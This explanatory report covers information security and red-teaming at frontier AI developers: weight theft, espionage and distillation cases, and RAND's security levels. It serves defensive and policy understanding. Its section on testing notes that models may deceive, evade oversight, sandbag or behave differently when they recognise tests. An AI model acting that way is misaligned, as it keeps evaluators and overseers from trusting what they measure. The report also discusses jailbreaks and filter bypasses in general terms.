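# Information security and outside red-teaming at frontier AI developers

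## What do information security and outside red-teaming mean at an AI company?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are called frontier developers. Information security at these companies means stopping people from stealing, altering or using their models, research and data without permission. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system, with the owner's consent, to find its flaws before someone else does. Outside red-teaming is done by people who do not belong to the company. Governments, customers and many researchers now expect both information security and red-teaming from frontier developers.

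### From training run to product

The core of a modern AI system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the network makes predictions about examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Together, the trained weights determine how the network behaves.

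The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through that data for weeks or months, producing a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model with curated examples and rewards for good outputs. Finally, engineers build it into a product with a chat interface, perhaps web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

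To serve the model, the company loads the weights onto machines in data centres and lets customers send requests over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets other software use the model. Customers receive answers and never touch the weights. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. For those models there is no file left to steal, and most of what follows concerns the closed kind.)

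This process leaves the company with several things that a thief might want. The weights matter most, since anyone with a copy can run the model. Checkpoints are snapshots of the weights that engineers save during training, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model but without its safety training. A thief might also want the training code, or access to the unreleased models that staff and some outside testers use. These sometimes include "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to answer any request, including harmful ones.

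*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An insight may be in code, a design document, a slide for management and several people's heads at once, and some are small enough to pass on in a few sentences of casual conversation. Stolen weights give a thief a working model the same day. To use a stolen insight, the thief has to supply chips, data and engineers, but can then apply it to one model after another.

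### Security, safeguards and alignment

People often confuse three kinds of failure. An intruder may copy the model's weights from the company's servers. A paying customer may persuade the model to help with a cyberattack. Or, with no attacker involved, the model may delete a user's files because that was the quickest way to finish a task.

Only the first is plainly a failure of information security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes under information security the theft of weights, sensitive research or customer data, the sabotage of AI systems, and unauthorised use of the company's computers. The customer's trick is misuse. The defences against misuse, called safeguards, are trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, and an input that gets past them is a jailbreak. The deleted files are an alignment problem, because alignment is about whether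 a model acts as its developers and users intend.

The three problems can overlap. For example, an intruder who tampers with the training data could plant a hidden behaviour in the model, so that a security failure shows up as misalignment. The distinction is still useful in practice because different teams are responsible for each problem, and good results on one are no evidence about the others. A company whose model refuses every dangerous request may still have poorly secured servers.

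### How red-teaming reached AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) began using red teams against classified computer systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to test their defences. In June 1997 the NSA acted as the red team in Eligible Receiver, an unannounced Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks.

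In a parallel tradition, red teams challenge the assumptions behind a plan and do not have to break into anything. The Pentagon set up such teams, and a training centre at Fort Leavenworth, after the attacks of September 2001. Majumdar and colleagues think AI companies have adopted too little of this tradition. In their view, red-teaming should begin when a company is deciding whether to build a system at all, and should cover the organisation and its incentives, whereas current practice mostly looks for flaws in a model that already exists.

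The term "red teaming" spread through the AI industry in 2022 and 2023, and its meaning became looser. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI spoke jointly that month, tried to define it. The Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) acknowledges that the term lacked a clear definition, then defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

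The four case studies that the Frontier Model Forum attached to this definition show how much red-teaming varies in practice. At Microsoft, more than 20 specialists explored the raw GPT-4 model, and later more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, in weekly rounds. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals to probe GPT-4 before release. Google DeepMind had one language model write about 500,000 questions to provoke offensive replies from another. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could help someone cause biological harm, and taught those experts how to jailbreak it. Although the definition covers infrastructure, none of the four exercises, as described, was an attack on a company's own network.

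Organizations have continued to use "red-teaming" in different ways. The UK communications regulator Ofcom uses it to mean attacking a model with prompts to see whether it generates harmful content. OpenAI uses it more narrowly in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), to mean stress-testing particular safeguards. The company separates this from "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists tried out biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. Such probing is close to what Anthropic had called red-teaming two years earlier. When a company reports that outsiders red-teamed its model, readers therefore learn little unless it also states what the outsiders attacked and what they were looking for.

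### Five activities under one name

**Penetration testing** targets the company itself. Authorised experts simulate a cyberattack on its networks, machines and staff to see how far a real intruder would get. The test may not involve the model at all. A successful break-in proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that the company is secure. Brundage and colleagues point out that a real state attacker might succeed where a simulated one did not.

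**Dangerous-capability evaluation** tests what a model could do if someone misused it or if it misbehaved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of pre-release evaluation places this work after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer adds safeguards, because the aim is to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Testers may train the model further or give it extra tools. In an "uplift study", one group of people attempts steps of a hazardous task with the model, and another attempts them with only web search. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of how much the model helps.

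**Safeguard testing** checks whether anyone can get past the defences once they are in place. Testers look for jailbreaks, especially universal ones, which work across many harmful requests. This is the core of what OpenAI calls red-teaming. Here too, finding no jailbreaks is weak evidence that the defences work. Bengio and colleagues warn that flaws often escape red teams, particularly those with little access or few resources.

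In **testing for misaligned behaviour**, evaluators put a model in situations where it might deceive, cheat or evade oversight without a malicious user prompting it, and watch what it does. This is difficult because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, or underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. For that reason, OpenAI has let some outside groups read its models' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

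**An audit**, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. An auditor may use the results of the other four activities as evidence, or repeat some of those activities, but also reads logs and minutes and interviews staff.

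Suppose a company plans to launch a model in June. In January, during training, a security firm hired to run a penetration test tricks an engineer into giving up a password and reaches the servers that hold the checkpoints. The company then fixes the weakness. By March the model follows instructions but has no safeguards. Outside biologists test it and find that it gives real help with a laboratory step at which novices usually fail, so the company trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter and starts monitoring accounts for suspicious use. In May a different team attacks the finished product and finds a single phrasing that gets past the filter on most forbidden topics. The engineers fix the flaw and the team tries again. During the same weeks, another group gives the model a simulated office job in which breaking a rule is the fastest way to succeed, and reads the model's reasoning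 as it works.

The auditor asks about all of this work, including whether the company closed the hole from January or only recorded that it had, whether the version the biologists tested was as capable as the one customers will get, who approved the launch, and whether anyone objected. If the company gives the model a web browser in July, it should repeat the safeguard tests, because a new tool can create a new way to get round the existing defences.

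### Practice, best practice, standard, duty

Nothing in that story shows that the company had to do any of it. A practice is something that companies do. It becomes a best practice when informed people broadly agree that it works better than the alternatives, so the label depends on the evidence and on who was asked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on "early best practices" for safety evaluations acknowledges that it is based on interviews and workshops with experts from the Forum's member companies, in a field with little scientific consensus.

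A standard is an expectation written down precisely enough for someone to check whether a company meets it. Penetration testing has reached this stage, with methods set out in several published documents, such as NIST SP 800-115, a guide from the US standards agency. Testing of AI models mostly has not. Anthropic described red-teaming AI systems as still more art than science in its 2023 brief for the Forum.

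A company has a legal duty only when a law or regulation compels it to act, whether or not a good standard exists. Public pledges are less binding. In July 2023, many leading companies promised measures that included model evaluation and red-teaming, according to a UK government paper on safety processes. Three months later, a US executive order directed developers to share the results of red-team safety tests and federal agencies to write guidelines for such tests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) criticises the order's language on this as strikingly vague. The US government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

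### Why security and outside testing depend on each other

In the imaginary release, the filter and the account monitoring run on the company's servers, outside the model, so someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without either. The thief can also train the model further so that it refuses less. The work done in May therefore protects the public only as long as nobody steals the weights. After a theft, the relevant result is the one from March, when the biologists saw what the model could do without safeguards.

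Outside testers also need access that security restricts. The biologists needed a version of the model without safeguards, and the misalignment group needed to see the model's reasoning before release. OpenAI acknowledges that such sensitive access calls for strict security measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, letting as few people and machines as possible hold any given secret, as the central principle for protecting insights, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes and governance records. Both can be right, but someone has to design an arrangement that satisfies both. For instance, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

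The third link is that security claims themselves need checking. A company may announce that its defences would stop a criminal gang, or that it has reached a given level on RAND's five-level security scale. It cannot publish the details that would prove such a claim, because they would also help an attacker. Customers and governments must then either take the company's word or rely on an outsider who has seen the evidence and tested the defences.

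## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what has been?

Outsiders can take four things from an AI developer. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model without the company's safeguards, and someone who steals an algorithmic insight has knowledge that helps them build new models. Someone who uses a restricted model without authorisation gets its answers, but the weights stay on the company's machines, and the company can end the access once it notices. Distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, requires only customer accounts, though often thousands of them, and produces a different model with some of the original's abilities.

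There are public cases of stolen secrets and unauthorised use, and detailed allegations of distillation. As of early December 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights has become public.

### Secrets taken from OpenAI and Google

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Two unnamed people familiar with the incident gave this account to The New York Times, whose article also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell law enforcement, and they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, according to Fox Business'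 *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). It is unknown how useful the stolen details were.

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is much better documented because it went to trial. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* sets out the prosecution's evidence. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding an AI company in China. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

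The files described the hardware and software for training and running models: Google's custom chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They did not contain a trained model. Ding was an employee, so he did not need to break in, and he copied files for about eleven months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors alleged an intern used Ding's identification card to make him seem to be at the office while he was in China promoting his company.

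Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is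 good evidence that an insider could take valuable secrets from a large and experienced company, but poor evidence about state espionage.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The company withheld it from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 more organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

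A small group from a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos on the same day. They guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic used for other models, and a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) adds that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

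The group gained use of the model and, as far as anyone has reported, nothing else. Bloomberg, which broke the story on 21 April, reported no cyberattacks by the group, whose members described themselves as curious. Anthropic, which was still investigating, said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment. By then the group had used the model for two weeks and still had access, which suggests that nobody was watching that environment closely.

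David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen, which seems right. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing from how easily the Discord group got in.

Criminals also steal ordinary access to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who took an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

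### The distillation allegations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to move skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model against the owner's terms.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, explains how a copier can use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The copier can have the stronger model write training examples, or get it to reveal its chain of thought for the weaker model to imitate. The stronger model can also clean errors out of training data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. Grading is valuable because a weak model cannot reliably judge, for example, whether a large program has been correctly converted into another programming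 language.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude over 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek and others to a US congressional committee (Liu, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the developers gained access through resellers who manage large pools of fake accounts. By September, it had accused seven developers in total.

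| Developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges or conduct alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
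| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count; ran a resale service through a shell company |
| SenseTime | not named | no count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The counts cover periods of different lengths, so they do not give a fair ranking. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way.

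Much of the alleged effort went into extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic sends customers a coded reference that its servers can look up later, instead of the full reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. On 30 September, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of using a similar method against its own models. It saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026). The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports that OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators were connected, and attributed only a "core cluster" to the people linked to Moonshot.

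China's Ministry of Commerce called the US allegations groundless on 9 September. It said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when that article appeared in June, and DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's complaint when Liu wrote in February.

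Both sides have obvious interests in this dispute. The accusations are based on the companies' own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic uses them to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The replies mostly defend distillation in general as a common practice, which does not explain thousands of accounts with false identities, if Anthropic's description of the accounts is accurate. Large-scale extraction probably took place, since two competing companies describe such similar methods, but it is much less certain how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

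Within days of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, US officials accused the company of distilling American models. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that there was no evidence, and OpenAI's president would not confirm the charge, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI's later disclosure does not settle the matter, because the campaign it described began on 1 July but stayed small until late in the month, so most of that material came too late for Kimi K3. Anthropic's count for Moonshot starts in May, so it fits the charge better.

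### Spies, and thefts that nobody has reported

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the claim along with Coxon's view that the companies vet their staff too lightly. His estimate is a former insider's opinion, and weak vetting would make infiltration easier but is not evidence that it has happened. The nearest documented case is Ding's, but he worked at Google, and the court did not find that he was serving a government.

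The lack of reported weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, and it came out only because insiders talked to a newspaper. The Mythos Preview case became public because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice the theft. The lack of reports is better evidence against theft by people who want money or attention, because they would probably try to sell the weights, demand a ransom or publish them. An intelligence service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret and use the model privately.

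### How much would stolen weights be worth?

Weight theft arguably matters less than all this implies. Chinese developers tend to publish their weights, and their models trail the American ones by months. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview. If competitors can catch up that fast, a thief gains only a few months. Distillation further weakens the case for guarding weights because, as CNAS points out, it gets around the defences companies have built for them.

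But a few months can matter a great deal. Project Glasswing tried to give defenders a head start of roughly that length. An attacker who had copied the weights in April would have had the model's abilities while the flaws it could find were still unpatched. No company can recall copied weights, though Anthropic could in principle shut out the Discord group.

Distillation is also a poor substitute for theft when the model is not publicly available. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. It also says that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to a competitor's model. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 apparently came close to Mythos, so restricting a model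 does not stop others from reaching similar abilities in other ways.

It is unclear how much of a model's ability distillation can transfer. CNAS notes that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It offers suggestive but indirect evidence from the volume of data. The exchanges alleged in February would amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens (the small units of text that models process), by one researcher's estimate. All the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model came to an estimated 6.4 billion. But volume is a crude measure of value, and Kimi K3 still lagged behind the leading American models when Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* assessed it in July.

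The shortage of chips in China makes stolen weights more valuable but also limits their use. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer. Stolen weights would spare such a company a training run it lacks the chips for. It would still need many chips to serve the model to millions of customers, or to run thousands of copies on research. Anyone who held the weights could also distil from the model with all of its reasoning visible, and the developer would have no accounts to ban.

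The value of stolen weights depends on the model and the thief. Criminals would gain little from stealing a model that a free one nearly matches. A state with capable laboratories would save months of work and much computing, and those months would matter more if AI systems began to speed up AI research. The argument that open weights and distillation make theft less valuable is weakest for a model that its developer has withheld as too dangerous, because for the first few months there may be no substitute to download or copy.

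## What does strong security require, level by level?

How much security a company needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. A good password policy may stop a hobbyist, but it does little against an intelligence service that can bribe an engineer or tamper with a delivery of servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five kinds of attacker, lists the ways each might steal a model's weights, and sets out the defences that would probably stop them. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and collected hundreds of examples of real attacks. Later work on AI security has largely kept the report's vocabulary.

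### Five attackers and 38 ways in

RAND grades attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and matches each grade to a security level. For example, a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for OC5 in the last row below.

| Attacker | Typical example | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
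|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal group, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
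| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider has far less money and skill than a criminal gang but starts with access to the company's systems. RAND groups the two because defending against either costs about the same. OC4 and OC5 differ mostly in how much priority a state gives the operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so the same country may belong in either row, depending on how badly it wants a particular model.

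The budgets also leave out what the attacker already has. A state that has spent years building hacking tools and recruiting agents can reuse them, so another operation may cost it little.

RAND then sorts 38 methods of attack, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories.

| Category | Number of vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to take control of a machine |
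| Compromising credentials | 4 | Steals or guesses an employee's login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks, or secretly weakens, the encryption or login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a badly configured server or a less protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or reconstructs the model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Taps lines, records stray signals or gets into a disconnected network |
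| Physical access | 7 | Plants a device, breaks in or, at the extreme, sends soldiers |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampers with equipment or code, or goes through a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens or plants an employee, or gains leverage over the company |

Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets. Hackers got into the password company LastPass through a media program on an employee's home computer, using a flaw the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Others reached the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the connected device.

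Some attacks use a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. One sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and capable states may hold dozens.

The categories are largely independent routes to the same file, so a company cannot make up for weak protection against one by protecting well against another. For example, excellent software security does not stop a bribed engineer from stealing the file.

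### How the feasibility table works

RAND scores each class of attacker from 1 to 5 on every attack vector. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. In an example from the press release issued with the study (RAND, 2024), an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software that trains and runs a model, and so scores 1. The most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance, and so scores 5.

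These percentages are the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several steps remain, so the percentages are not the chance that someone steals the weights. For example, if a theft requires three independent steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance at each, the attacker completes all three about half the time.

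Repeated attempts make success more likely. If ten amateurs each had an independent 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65 percent. Real attempts are less independent, because all ten fail if the company's software doesn't contain the flaw they need.

RAND also uses the scores to assign defences to security levels, generally placing each defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the attack it counters. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it begin at SL3. Placing a trained agent in a job at the company scores 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so defences against it begin at SL4. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for everyone below OC4, and a company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled staff could overlook all eight.

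### What each level adds

SL1 is ordinary office security. The company restricts access to sensitive files, logs who opens the weights, asks for proof of identity besides a password, and installs software updates within about two weeks. A company gets much of this by using modern platforms and a reputable cloud provider. In RAND's view, SL1 stops only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2, the company applies good standard practice everywhere, because an opportunistic professional attacker looks for any machine left unprotected. It keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system. Staff log in with a physical security key, which resists the fake login pages that can capture a password and a texted code. Outside specialists test the defences, and a qualified response team is on call day and night. SL2 does not cover insiders, though they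 are one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

At SL3, the company assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as an employee's login, a zero-day, or a better understanding of the system than its builders have. It reduces the number of copies of the model weights and the number of people with access, makes everyone use restricted interfaces, and starts an insider-threat programme. It also hires an elite outside team to attack it and gives the team the source code and an employee's login. The company has at least two dozen security staff, or five percent of all employees if that is more. They maintain two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

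SL4 should stop most operations by states. The company moves the weights to physically separate machines, uses hardware to limit how much data can leave them, and bans phones nearby. It needs four independent layers of defence and about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state attackers. The security team can veto product decisions, and the company checks whether any of its investors could be a route for foreign pressure.

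SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the strongest states, though the standard is only that one could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most of them. SL5 requires armed guards at the site, eight independent layers of security, and a rule that nobody works on the system alone. If the system breaks down, staff must leave it down rather than connect an outside device to repair it. In 2024, RAND wrote that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

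### Copies, people and approvals

RAND urged companies to adopt several of the main measures first: centralising copies of the model weights, authorising fewer people to access them, hardening interfaces, setting up insider-threat programmes and using confidential computing. In May 2024 none of these measures was in wide use, though RAND thought companies could introduce all of them within a year.

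Researchers often copy a model to whichever server they are using because it is convenient. The company must then defend every copy, since a thief can steal the least protected one. At SL3, a company therefore keeps the weights in a few managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy. This also makes monitoring possible, because security staff know where the copies are. They can add a fake copy as bait, in a place where no employee has any reason to look, and set an alarm on it. Many of the experts RAND consulted doubted that such "honeypots" work.

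Authorising fewer people leaves attackers fewer targets, since anyone with access can be deceived, bribed or threatened, and their laptop can be hacked. RAND's example for SL3 allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights with a limit on what comes out, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people at most, while others thought a cut of that size was unnecessary or impractical. The dispute matters less if the interfaces are good, because most researchers need to use the model but don't need the weights file itself.

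Approval by two people blocks an attacker who has bribed one employee or taken over one account. Software enforces the rule by holding any change to the code guarding the weights until a second authorised person accepts it. The rule fails if someone can bypass it, such as by using an emergency override or editing the files directly. An attacker who controls two employees' computers could also propose and approve a change overnight, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, during which other staff can notice the change and stop it. For operations on the weights themselves, Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can act alone. These measures help little if the two people are working together, or if the second approves requests without reading them.

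An insider-threat programme tries to find people who might misuse legitimate access. At SL3 the company checks the background of every employee, screens those with access to the weights every six months, tells them that it monitors their use, and makes it easy to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking secrets. In almost 40 percent of cases, people around the offender had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports encouraging reporting, but it also suggests that in most cases colleagues had no warning signs to report.

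Even loyal employees can be recruited, because recruiters can hide who they work for and tailor their story to the target. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may hear from someone who claims to want to slow it down. At SL4, the company vets people with direct access under a programme like the one the United States uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

### Interfaces and confidential computing

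A hardened interface lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. RAND offers three designs. Staff can use only functions that the security team has checked, run any code but take out very little data, or work freely in a sealed room on a computer with no outside connections. Any of these would hinder both a dishonest researcher and an outsider with a researcher's login.

Checking functions is difficult because one that looks harmless can expose all the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a short program can call it repeatedly to read them all. An engineer who can choose any training objective and read the resulting score can also work out the weights from the scores. All three designs also hinder research because they don't work with popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, which read the weights directly.

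Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. At that moment, anyone who controls the server might read them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap with a sealed area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The process has four steps:

1. The sealed area generates its own encryption key, which never leaves it.
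2. The company encrypts the weights so that only this key can unlock them.
3. The hardware checks that the code about to run carries an approved signature, and can prove this to a remote computer.
4. The approved code decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the model, and releases only its answer.

This blocks an attacker who has taken over the rest of the machine and a dishonest administrator at a cloud provider. It does not help if the approved code has a flaw that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about "composition attacks", in which an intruder chains together permitted operations to leak what none of them would leak alone.

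RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production use and did not resist physical attack. They have improved since, but Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and that commercial systems are still not designed to withstand attacks on the hardware itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most important work still to do in AI security, drawing on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth.

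### Suppliers, buildings and networks

Supply-chain checks deal with attackers who get in through something the company buys. At SL3, the company keeps an inventory of all its software and requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself if their staff, code or services could reach sensitive material. At SL4, devices with access to that material can run only programs on an approved list. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because each relies on so much other software, and a company might have to build its own. SL4 also calls for signed records of how a supplier built each program. Such records can prove where a program came from, but a dishonest supplier can sign malicious code too.

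Physical security starts with guards and locks. At SL3, every route from a public area to the machines has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and staff regularly search the building for intruders and hidden devices. At SL4, technicians remove cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines and fill the USB ports with glue, which makes it harder for someone who gets into the room to connect anything.

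The company also has to consider the faint electromagnetic signals its electronic devices emit, which someone nearby may be able to record and interpret. This attack is known by the US government codename TEMPEST. At SL4, keeping the machines away from windows, thin shared walls and other people's equipment is enough. SL5 requires far more elaborate shielding.

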